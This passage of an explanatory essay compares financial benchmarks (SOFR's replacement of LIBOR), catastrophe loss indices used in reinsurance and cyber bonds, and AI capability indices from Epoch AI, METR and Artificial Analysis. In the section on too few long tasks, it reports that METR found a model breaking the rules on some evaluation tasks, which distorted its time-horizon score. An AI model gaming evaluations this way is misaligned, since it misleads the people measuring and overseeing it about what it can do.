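The law puts duties on users because an administrator outside the EU may ignore a European regulator, but a European bank cannot. According to Clifford Chance's *EU cuts scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025), banks, insurers and other supervised firms must not add references to a significant financial benchmark that is subject to a public warning. They also must not add references to any other index within the law's scope if its administrator is not on the EU register. Administrators outside the EU can get onto the register through recognition or endorsement, or if the EU accepts their home country's rules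 as equivalent. Ashurst notes that if a significant financial benchmark isn't approved in time, firms have to replace it in their financial instruments.

A cheaper regime for small indices fits IOSCO's request that rules be proportionate, but size measures only how many contracts use an index. A small index based on the opinions of five firms with a stake in the result could be much easier to rig than a large one based on share prices, and the authorities would have to notice it and designate it themselves.

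### From LIBOR to SOFR

Bailey also announced in 2017 that his agency would stop persuading banks to submit answers after 2021. A committee of banks and other firms convened by the Federal Reserve had already picked a successor for dollar contracts, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US Treasury securities as collateral, in what traders call the repo market.

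SOFR is a volume-weighted median of actual loans. The data come from the settlement bank BNY, a clearing house and a Treasury research office, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026). The New York Fed publishes the rate at about 8 a.m. each business day. Suppose there are $100 billion of loans at 4.28 per cent, $300 billion at 4.30, $400 billion at 4.31, $150 billion at 4.35 and $50 billion at 4.50. Counting up from the lowest rate, the middle dollar of the $1 trillion falls at 4.31 per cent, which becomes the rate. A trader who wanted to raise it would need more than $600 billion of extra loans at higher rates, whereas one phone call was enough to change a bank's LIBOR submission.

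The loans behind SOFR came to about $1 trillion a day in its early years and more than $2 trillion by 2024. Federal Reserve officials had estimated that large banks' three-month borrowing, the market behind the most popular LIBOR, was around half a billion dollars on a typical day. But SOFR leaves out $5.0 trillion in private two-party deals, out of a US repo market that averaged $12.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Finadium's *OFR sizes US repo market at $12.6 trillion for Q3 2025*.

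Old contracts were the hardest part of the change. Their fallback terms were typically designed for LIBOR being missing for a day or two. Many floating-rate notes required an agent to ask a few banks for quotes and, if the banks declined, to reuse the last published LIBOR. Once LIBOR ended permanently, reusing that rate would have made the notes fixed-rate until they matured.

ISDA, the derivatives trade body, wrote new wording for swaps. If the administrator or its regulator announced that LIBOR had ended, or that it no longer represented its market, the swap would switch to:

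replacement rate = SOFR compounded over the period + fixed spread

The spread compensates for LIBOR's bank credit and term premiums. It is the median difference between LIBOR and compounded SOFR over the previous five years, which was 0.26161 per cent for three-month dollar LIBOR. If SOFR compounds to 5 per cent over a 90-day quarter, a $100 million swap pays 5.26 per cent, or about $1,315,000. Thousands of firms adopted the wording for all their existing swaps by signing a single protocol. Bonds were harder to change because this often needs the consent of every holder. In 2022 Congress passed a law that moved contracts without a workable fallback to SOFR plus the same spreads.

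The sterling, yen, euro and Swiss franc panels ended at the end of 2021, and the dollar panel ended on 30 June 2023. ICE published a synthetic dollar LIBOR, calculated from SOFR, until September 2024 for contracts that the parties had been unable to change. Replacing LIBOR took six years from Bailey's speech, so Wheatley was probably right that a quick replacement would have been dangerous.

### What SOFR leaves out

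The main objection to SOFR is that it contains no bank credit risk. When banks look shaky, their unsecured borrowing costs rise. A LIBOR loan passed that increase on to the customer, but a SOFR loan doesn't. In late March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, three-month dollar LIBOR was about 1.45 per cent and SOFR was close to zero. Under the new wording, a lender would have received roughly 0.3 per cent for the following quarter. On a $100 million loan, that is over $280,000 less than under LIBOR. Companies also draw heavily on their credit lines in a panic, so banks would be lending most when their margins were thinnest. Smaller US banks, which can't always borrow cheaply against Treasuries, raised this objection before the switch.

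But most users of LIBOR arguably never wanted exposure to banks. HM Treasury was told in a 2012 consultation that pension funds and insurers did not need the credit element in their long-term swaps. It is also odd for a manufacturer's interest bill to rise because its bank is in trouble. Bloomberg launched a credit-sensitive rate, BSBY, for lenders who disagreed. US regulators warned that it relied on the same sort of thin market as LIBOR, and Bloomberg closed it in November 2024.

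SOFR can also jump for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a shortage of cash on a tax date. *SOFR futures volumes surge as overnight repo rates spike* recorded a rate of 5.25 per cent on 17 September 2019, which was more than double the previous day's. Compounding the daily rates over a quarter smooths out most of such a jump, because one day at three points above normal adds only about 0.03 points to the quarter's rate.

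Traders still mind SOFR's volatility. Repo rates spiked again in September 2025, and trading in overnight swaps on the federal funds rate, at which banks borrow overnight without collateral, reached nearly $12 trillion that month, up from $2.8 trillion in January. Similar swaps on SOFR fell to almost half that volume, according to *Repo stress drove 2025 SOFR-to-fed funds swap pivot*. Uncertainty about monetary policy also contributed, since the Federal Reserve targets the federal funds rate. But that rate is based on roughly $100 billion of loans a day, a small fraction of SOFR's volume, so these traders accepted a rate based on less lending because it was steadier.

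## Catastrophe loss indices used by insurers

A catastrophe loss index estimates the total cost to insurers of one disaster, such as a hurricane. SOFR is the median rate on loans made that day, but hurricane damage has no daily market, so someone has to collect the claims and add them up. American insurers have relied on such totals since 1949. The totals matter most in reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy against their own losses, because some reinsurance contracts base their payouts on the industry's total loss.

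### From a storm to a total

Property Claim Services (PCS), part of the data company Verisk, compiles the US figures using the method described in Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*. When PCS expects an event to cause more than $25 million of damage and to affect many policyholders and insurers, it gives the event a serial number. It then asks insurers in each affected state for their losses so far and their reserves for claims still to come, trying to reach insurers with at least 70 per cent of the state's premiums. It excludes uninsured damage and the federal flood insurance scheme, as well as reinsurance, to avoid counting the same loss twice.

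PCS then scales the answers up to the whole market. If insurers with 80 per cent of home insurance report $1 billion, the estimate is 1 ÷ 0.80 = $1.25 billion. In Verisk's worked example, insurers with 58 per cent of commercial property insurance report $1.3 billion. Scaling that up would give $2.24 billion, but the example's estimate is $1.6 billion. Commercial losses are rare and very large, so PCS staff don't always scale them up, presumably because insurers that haven't answered may have no large claims. Their judgement lowers the example's total by about $640 million, from $4.1 billion.

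Subscribers get a first estimate after about two weeks. For large events, PCS repeats the survey until two rounds in a row produce the same estimate, which took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina. According to the guide, the cut-off for repeat surveys would rise from $250 million to $400 million in 2023. Verisk still gives $250 million on its current page about the service, which is careless for a number that contracts depend on.

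PERILS, a Zurich company founded in 2009, compiles the loss index for Europe. Nine insurers and reinsurers and one broker own it in equal shares. It generally reports a windstorm once insured losses pass €300 million in one country or €500 million across several. The first estimate is due within six weeks, with updates after three, six and twelve months, and PERILS closes the figure after 36 months at the latest. It also collects the value of insured property in each area, known as exposure, so users can tell whether a storm was expensive because it was violent or because it hit a region with many insured houses.

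First estimates are often too low. For a storm in January 2018, PERILS published successive estimates of €1,475 million, €1,629 million, €1,675 million and €1,672 million. The estimate for the August 2026 hailstorms in western Europe rose from about €3.3 billion in October (Evans, 2026, *Late August Euro SCS and hail event "Raphaela"*) to €3.6 billion six weeks later (Willard, 2026, *PERILS lifts insured loss estimate for SCS Raphaela to EUR 3.6bn*). Estimates can also fall, as the one for windstorm Nils did (Willard, August 2026, *PERILS reduces storm Nils insured market loss estimate to €695m*).

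### Contracts that pay on the total

The simplest contract is an industry loss warranty. An insurer pays a premium, and the seller pays a fixed sum if the industry's loss from one event exceeds an agreed figure.

In a catastrophe bond, investors hand over their money at the start and a separate company holds it in safe assets. The investors earn interest and a premium from the insurer, which is called the sponsor. If a disaster is bad enough, the sponsor gets some or all of the money. A bond on an industry index typically pays:

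payout = principal × (L − A) / (E − A)

L is the industry loss. A is the attachment point, below which the sponsor gets nothing, and E is the exhaustion point, above which it gets the full payout.

Suppose a €100 million bond that starts to pay out at an industry loss of €3.5 billion (A) and pays out in full at €4 billion (E) had covered the European windstorms of February 2022. Insurance Journal (2022) reported PERILS' first three loss estimates as €3.289 billion, €3.610 billion and €3.739 billion. The sponsor would have received nothing under the first estimate, €22 million under the second and €47.8 million under the third. The contract therefore has to specify which estimate counts, and investors can't get their money back until that estimate is published.

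Waiting for a loss figure causes more trouble when only informal estimates are available. After Typhoon Jebi hit Japan in 2018, no reliable agency was reporting the industry's loss, and reinsurers and funds faced trapped collateral and sometimes disputes as a result, according to Verisk's guide. PCS now covers Japan, but with a quicker method in which it asks a panel of insurers, reinsurers, brokers and investment funds to estimate the total loss, then applies its own judgement. Some of those funds probably hold contracts that depend on the resulting figure, as LIBOR's panel banks held swaps that depended on LIBOR.

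### An insurer that loses while the index stays low

Basis risk is the risk that an index moves differently from its user's losses. Suppose an insurer has 2 per cent of a state's home insurance. It buys a warranty that pays $100 million if a storm costs the industry more than $10 billion, expecting its own share of such a storm to be about $200 million. But it has 10 per cent of the market on one stretch of coast and 0.5 per cent everywhere else.

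| | Storm on the coast | Storm inland |
|---|---|---|
| Industry loss on that coast | $3.0 billion | none |
| Industry loss elsewhere | $6.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Industry total | $9.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Insurer's own loss | $334 million | $52 million |
| Warranty pays | nothing | $100 million |

The coastal storm costs the insurer $334 million, and the insurer receives nothing because the total is $200 million short. The inland storm leaves it $48 million better off.

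The insurer can reduce the problem by giving each area its own weight, a design that PERILS recommends. Here the weighted index would be:

10% × coastal loss + 0.5% × loss elsewhere

The weighted index comes to $334 million for the first storm and $52 million for the second, so a $200 million trigger correctly pays out for the first and not the second. Real weights never match an insurer's losses this closely. For example, its houses may have older roofs than their neighbours'. PERILS also gives losses by zone only from its third estimate, six months after the storm, so an insurer that wants a closer match has to wait longer for payment.

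An indemnity contract pays according to the insurer's own claims, so it has almost no basis risk, which is the risk that the payout won't match the insurer's losses. Because investors cover those claims, they have to worry that the insurer took on bad customers or settles claims too generously. If the contract pays on an index instead, they only need to trust the organization that compiles the index.

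### The Chicago futures and options

The Chicago Board of Trade launched futures on catastrophe losses in December 1992, a few months after Hurricane Andrew had bankrupted several insurers. The contracts settled on the ratio of losses to premiums at a sample of insurers over a quarter. Traders learned little about that ratio until the quarter ended, and each contract combined the losses from every event in the period.

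In 1995 the exchange switched to options on PCS totals, with separate indices for the nation, its regions and some states. Each index point stood for $100 million of insured losses and paid $200. A buyer who wanted cover for national losses between $4 billion and $6 billion could receive at most 20 points, or $4,000, per contract. Cover of $10 million would have taken 2,500 contracts, in a market where few people were selling. Trading stayed thin, and by 2000 the exchange had stopped offering the options.

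The better index evidently wasn't enough to make the options succeed. A bank that sells VIX futures can hedge with share options, but few assets, if any, rise in value when a hurricane makes landfall. Investors who knew little about storms had reason to fear trading against insurers who knew a lot. The statewide indices left insurers with basis risk, which they had little reason to accept once ordinary reinsurance became cheap in the late 1990s. An exchange-traded option also didn't clearly count as reinsurance in an insurer's accounts.

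Private contracts also came to use the same PCS totals. The parties to a warranty could choose the region, trigger and amount, and cover $10 million in one negotiation. Sellers usually also required the buyer to have suffered a loss of its own, which helped the contract qualify as reinsurance. Catastrophe bond investors got a specialist firm's estimate of the chance of losing their money, and sponsors could be paid from cash already held in an account. The data were good enough to settle contracts in both markets, so the Chicago failure was probably due to the contracts themselves and the shortage of sellers.

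### Cyber losses

A computer attack can also hit thousands of policyholders at once, and PCS extended its method to cyber catastrophes in 2018. It started with NotPetya, malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017, and set the threshold for such events at $250 million, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The PCS total includes "silent" losses, which fall on policies that weren't written to cover cyberattacks, such as property insurance.

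PERILS' index is narrower, covering only US policies that explicitly insure against cyber losses and only events that cost more than $500 million. CyberAcuView, an organisation that leading cyber insurers formed in 2021, collects and adds up the claims data. PERILS and CyberAcuView then both sign off the industry estimate within six months of the event and update it every quarter for up to three years.

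When PERILS and CyberAcuView launched their US cyber industry loss index in September 2023, CyberAcuView said that no event since 2019 had passed $500 million in losses, though NotPetya would have, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. PERILS hopes the database will help people build better cyber models, but a modeller can learn little from such a short history and an index that reports an event every few years.

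The index also did not cover its first major test case, because it originally counted only malicious events. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm CyberCube put insured losses at up to $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). The outage was accidental, so the index excluded it regardless of the size of the loss. PERILS (2024) extended the index to accidents from 1 October.

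### One event or several

People argue about where one storm ends and the next begins, even though storms have locations and dates. The February 2022 windstorms were three separate low-pressure systems within a week, and PERILS counted them as one event. Its rules leave this decision to its "sole discretion", and one factor is whether insurers can tell which storm caused which damage. The payout on any per-event contract depends on how events are counted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, juries decided that the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others', a difference worth billions of dollars.

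Cyber events are harder to separate. Suppose one gang uses the same software flaw against three groups of companies over four months, causing losses of $300 million, $200 million and $150 million. The combined $650 million would pass the PERILS threshold if the attacks counted as one event, but none of the three would pass it separately. PCS requires the acts in an event to share a common source, cause, scenario or mechanism, and to affect more than one insurer and more than one policyholder. "Scenario" could be read broadly, and PCS is the sole judge. The catastrophe bonds that some people have proposed for AI losses would also need a rule for deciding which losses belong to the same event.

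In October 2025, faults at Amazon's cloud service and, nine days later, at Microsoft's caused widespread outages. CyberCube estimated the insured losses from the first at $38 million to $581 million, according to Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance statisticians. The causes were unrelated, so a rule that groups losses by common cause would count the outages as two events. Either could then fall below a threshold that the two would pass together, even though an insurer with customers on both clouds pays for both.

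Outsiders' estimates of a loss vary too much to settle these questions. Microsoft 365, an email and office service, failed for roughly 38 hours in November 2026. CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely be under $100 million, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). Much of the uncertainty is about policy terms. Many policies pay for lost business only after a wait of eight to twelve hours, and some cover only malicious attacks. The estimates are for worldwide losses, but PERILS counts only US losses, so the outage will probably stay below its threshold.

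### Cyber bonds and their triggers

Most cyber bonds don't use the index. A Geneva Association list of early deals shows that the insurers AXIS, Chubb and Beazley, which issued bonds in late 2023, all chose to be paid on their own losses. Beazley did the same with a $300 million bond in December 2025, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*. This is understandable because the index is so new that a sponsor can't yet tell how closely its own losses would follow it. But PERILS reported in 2024 that some bonds and warranties had used the index.

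The Cumulus Re bonds pay based on the length of an outage rather than on either kind of loss. They pay if named cloud providers stop delivering certain services in certain US regions for longer than a set period, reportedly 24 hours, according to Artemis, a news site that covers this market. Anyone can time an outage, so payment needs no claims survey. But the October 2025 Amazon outage caused insured losses without triggering the bond, because it lasted only up to 12 hours. Investors seem to like the design, and the 2026 bond grew to $35 million, according to Insurance Business' *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks*.

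The cyber bond market is still small. No cyber bond of the main type, sold to large institutions under US Rule 144A, had been issued in 2026 by early September, according to Evans (2026) in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*. The rating agency S&P blamed plentiful ordinary reinsurance, Willard (2026) reported in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*. Cheap reinsurance had also hurt the Chicago options. Beazley returned to the market in November, seeking at least $200 million, according to Evans (2026) in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*.

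Use of the data is also spreading to cyber risk. In August 2026 the broker Lockton Re arranged what it believes is the first industry loss warranty to combine property and cyber catastrophes (Evans, 2026, *Lockton Re executes ILW covering property cat and cyber risks*). PERILS also plans to report cyber losses in the UK and Europe (Adler, 2025, *Perils to track cyber incident losses in UK and Europe*).

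### Why competitors hand over their claims

An insurer wants to know the industry's total losses, which it can't work out alone. But it doesn't want rivals to see its own claims, because they show where it does business and how well it chooses customers. PERILS removes the names from each insurer's data on arrival, checks the figures, adds them to the total and deletes the originals. Its ten shareholders never see what other insurers reported. Competition law requires some such arrangement, because rivals who swap detailed figures directly could use them to fix prices.

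Adding up insurers' losses keeps each insurer's figure confidential only if enough of them report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. This is one reason it is hard to start an index for a small market or a new kind of loss.

The compiler also needs to be an outsider because the insurers have a stake in the total. In the coastal storm above, the insurer would have received $100 million if the industry's loss had been just over $200 million higher. If the reporting insurers had 70 per cent of the market and the compiler scaled up their answers in proportion, the insurer could have raised the total that much by adding about $140 million to its own report of $334 million. PERILS checks data for quality and completeness but does not audit them. Still, an insurer that reports 42 per cent too much will have trouble matching that figure to its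 accounts, whereas a LIBOR bank's answer left no comparable record. Once the original reports are deleted, an outside auditor can't recalculate a disputed total. PERILS also reserves the right to change its method at any time, without the consultation that the IOSCO Principles call for with financial benchmarks.

A catastrophe loss index works only if every insurer reports on the same event. A claims department knows the date a roof was damaged, but it needs the compiler's event dates and event number to know which total the claim belongs to. PERILS does not let insurers decide what counts as a storm, although it lets each one decide which property is commercial and which is industrial.

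## AI capability indices

A catastrophe loss index adds up damage that has already happened. AI has no such record, but it has thousands of test scores, and a capability index combines them into a single scale of how capable a model is. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the non-profit organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" in hours, and the company Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index. None of them measures harm, so anyone who treats them as indicators of AI risk is assuming that harm rises with capability.

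### Models and tests on one scale

Epoch AI finds that individual AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. The ECI addresses this by combining benchmarks of different ages and difficulties, 41 of them in June 2026. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

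Epoch AI uses this formula for the score it expects a model to get on an AI benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 0.1, two models ten points apart would score as follows:

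| AI benchmark | Difficulty | Model at 150 | Model at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 150 | 50% | 73% |
| Easy | 110 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The same gap in capability produces a difference of 23 percentage points on the hard test and about one on the easy test. If the easy test has 100 questions, one lucky answer could reverse the ranking. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar case and finds that a score of 50 per cent determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95 per cent determines it only to within 4.

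The formula also lets Epoch compare two tests even if no model has taken both. Suppose every slope is 0.1. An old model scores 88 per cent on test X and 27 per cent on test Y, and a new model scores 73 per cent on Y and 50 per cent on test Z. The old model's ability is then 20 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's, while the new model's ability is 10 points above Y's difficulty and level with Z's. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the old one, and Z is 40 points harder than X.

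In this example, the estimates of the new model's ability and Z's difficulty both depend on Y, so Epoch would overestimate both if the developer had trained the model on Y's questions. The real index has many linking tests like Y, so one bad test distorts it less, but several tests that developers have all trained on could still distort it.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near either end carry little information. It sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. The numbers mean nothing alone, but a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

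The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch accepts that developers may report only their most flattering results, and relies on the other two sources to limit the bias. This helps most with models that Epoch has tested heavily, and less with a new model that has only four or five scores.

### The ECI in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score, 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering (Epoch AI puts the rate for other models at 6). A five-point lead therefore equals about four months of progress.

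The uncertainty is large compared with the gaps between leading models. In the summer, Epoch's estimate for Claude Fable 5 was 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The intervals for Claude Opus 5 (158.9 to 164.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol (158.7 to 164.4) overlapped it so much that nobody could rank the three models with any confidence. Intervals widen with distance from the two fixed points. GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, had an interval 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Fable 5.

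In the autumn Epoch moved to a Bayesian method, which produces a probability distribution for each model's score and lets Epoch state how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent chance for Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more useful than a pair of overlapping intervals, because much of the uncertainty is probably common to both models. For example, if Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of the hardest tests, the scores of all the leading models will move together.

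Old scores change too, because each new result affects the whole calculation. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166 by 23 October. By 11 November Astra was at 169. The Bayesian method probably explains only part of these changes, since it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Astra's three-point rise equals roughly two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Such revisions are acceptable in a research series, as they are for the Federal Reserve's excess bond premium, but a contract that paid out when a model reached 168 would have paid out on Astra's November score and not on its earlier one.

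A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics, where Astra had 170, and software engineering, where Astra had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167. An insurer covering software written by AI would presumably want the software engineering score.

### Difficulty measured in hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time. An index in hours is easier to explain to a politician than an ECI of 174. But a four-hour horizon is easy to misread as meaning that the model works for four hours, when AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

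Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they can earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they have not finished within eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours.

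Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical contractor. METR nevertheless thinks its times are probably too long, because contractors start without the background of someone who works on the project every day. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead. These are presumably among the longest tasks, given the eight-hour limit.

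METR then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is Epoch's formula with task length in place of an estimated difficulty. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 88 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 12 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

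METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which in this example is about an hour and a half. The same curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes. METR does not publish that figure, because estimating it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. This is unfortunate for insurers, who care more about the one failure in a hundred than about tasks a model gets right half the time.

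### Too few long tasks

The curve's position depends on tasks the model sometimes fails. Once a model succeeds at almost every task under eight hours, only the longest tasks can show where its success rate drops. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or more.

Suppose those five tasks each take 20 hours, β is 1, and the success rate on them alone determines the curve. A model that solves two of them has a horizon of about 15 hours, compared with 26 hours for three and 52 for four. If it solves all five, the horizon has no upper limit. A single task, which might be faulty, can therefore double the result.

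In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and dropped some flawed old ones. METR (2026) warned that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August it had added no other model, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among those without a figure. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the last well-measured model near the top was arguably Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

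Cheating makes the shortage worse. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it broke the rules on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said that none of these was a robust measurement. It was right not to settle on a number, and this was much better than repeating the last value, as the VIX does, but it left users without a figure for a leading model.

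### Revisions to the trend

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, it estimated that they had doubled every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, according to Wikiwand. That is about sevenfold growth a year instead of about threefold. Most of the gap comes from the different periods, but the new version also made recent progress look about 20 per cent faster. The published measurements changed again in March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data.

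The ECI gives a similar pace. When Epoch launched it, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be, because the five-point rule came from comparing the two indices and both cover many of the same models.

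The shape of the trend is less certain than its direction. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-rising hyperbola. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, refitted the data with one model covering every stage of the analysis and reached the conclusion in its title. It also argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. This dispute matters more for forecasting when AI will manage month-long tasks, which depends on the trend's shape, than for ranking today's models.

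### The Artificial Analysis average

The Intelligence Index has the simplest rule of the three, a weighted average of scores on nine tests. In version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, four categories count for a quarter each:

| Category | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% |
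| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to real software) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% |
| | CritPt (physics problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, and avoiding false ones) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (difficult exam questions) | 10% |

Nobody estimates these weights from data, so they reflect the company's view of what matters. Another firm could reasonably give factual accuracy half the total weight and rank a different model first.

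AA-Briefcase, one of the largest components, produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo is a system from chess in which players gain points by beating opponents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index converts the rating with (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An Elo of 1,694 becomes 0.597, which adds about 9 points to the index. A model rated 1,685 would get only 0.07 points less.

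AI models also do much of the marking. On AA-Briefcase, panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check the work and compare rival submissions, with one panel member making each judgement. Mixing the judges should dilute any bias towards a judge's own family of models, but it would not remove a bias that all three share, such as one towards long, polished reports. It also gives companies outside the panel a reason to complain.

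Safety filters also complicate capability scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards passed about 8 per cent of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so its score describes the service a customer would receive rather than Fable 5 alone. That choice is defensible for buyers, but someone studying what the model could do without its safeguards would need a different number. Vals AI, another testing firm, published scores both with and without the substitute's answers.

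### What a new version does to the index

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. Version 5.0, in October, gave 65 per cent of the total weight to new or revised tests. When a new test replaces one with a weight of 10 per cent, a model that scored 90 on the old test and 40 on the new one immediately loses five points on the index.

Changes like this make the index's history hard to read. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.2 led in January with 51. TokenFeed's *Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 took first place in July with 61. Fable 5's score must therefore have dropped to 61 or below, probably because a new version of the index came out in June. In August Artificial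 Analysis (2026) replaced some of the AI graders and put Opus 5 at 63. A plot of the published top scores would show AI getting worse in July and then improving in August without any new model.

Retiring old tests is sensible, since the best models had largely mastered three of those removed in January. Comparisons between models are still fair within one version, so Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model results, records the date and version with each score. Epoch instead kept saturated tests in the ECI because they connect today's models to those of 2023. The Intelligence Index is probably better for choosing a model now, but the ECI is clearly better for tracking a trend over several years.

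Two models can also be closer than their ranks suggest. In September Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest effort setting, against 63 for Opus 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5.1's lead on one component was within the confidence interval. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The ECI and the Intelligence Index thus ranked the same model first, despite using different tests and rules.

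### Scores and performance in use

Agreement between two indices shows that they measure something in common, but not that it predicts how well a model works in a company. The evidence so far on whether it does is mostly discouraging.

Software is the best-studied case. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike most office work. Artificial Analysis has responded to such criticism by including FrontierCode, which measures whether a maintainer would accept the change.

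Epoch tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate Epoch. The number of tasks is small, and the judges were assessing models that might replace them, but they were also best placed to recognise good work. Mantell and Stewart report that in one round of reviews of other organisations' AI benchmarks, Epoch verified one of eight, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge four. Flaws in benchmarks carry over to any capability index that uses them.

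An average score also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. METR describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A business could safely hand over the first third if it knew which tasks they were, but it can't identify them from task length alone.

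In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as agents, measuring how consistently they behaved across runs, how well they handled small changes to a task, how predictably they failed and how severe their errors were. Recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If that holds generally, a rising capability index is a poor guide to how often accidents happen, which is one reason insurers distrust AI benchmarks.

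It also isn't obvious whether greater capability raises or lowers expected losses. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but people trust it with harder tasks and give it more access. It can also do more damage if someone misuses it. A higher score could therefore mean lower expected losses for a firm that uses AI to summarise documents and higher ones for a firm worried about cyberattacks.

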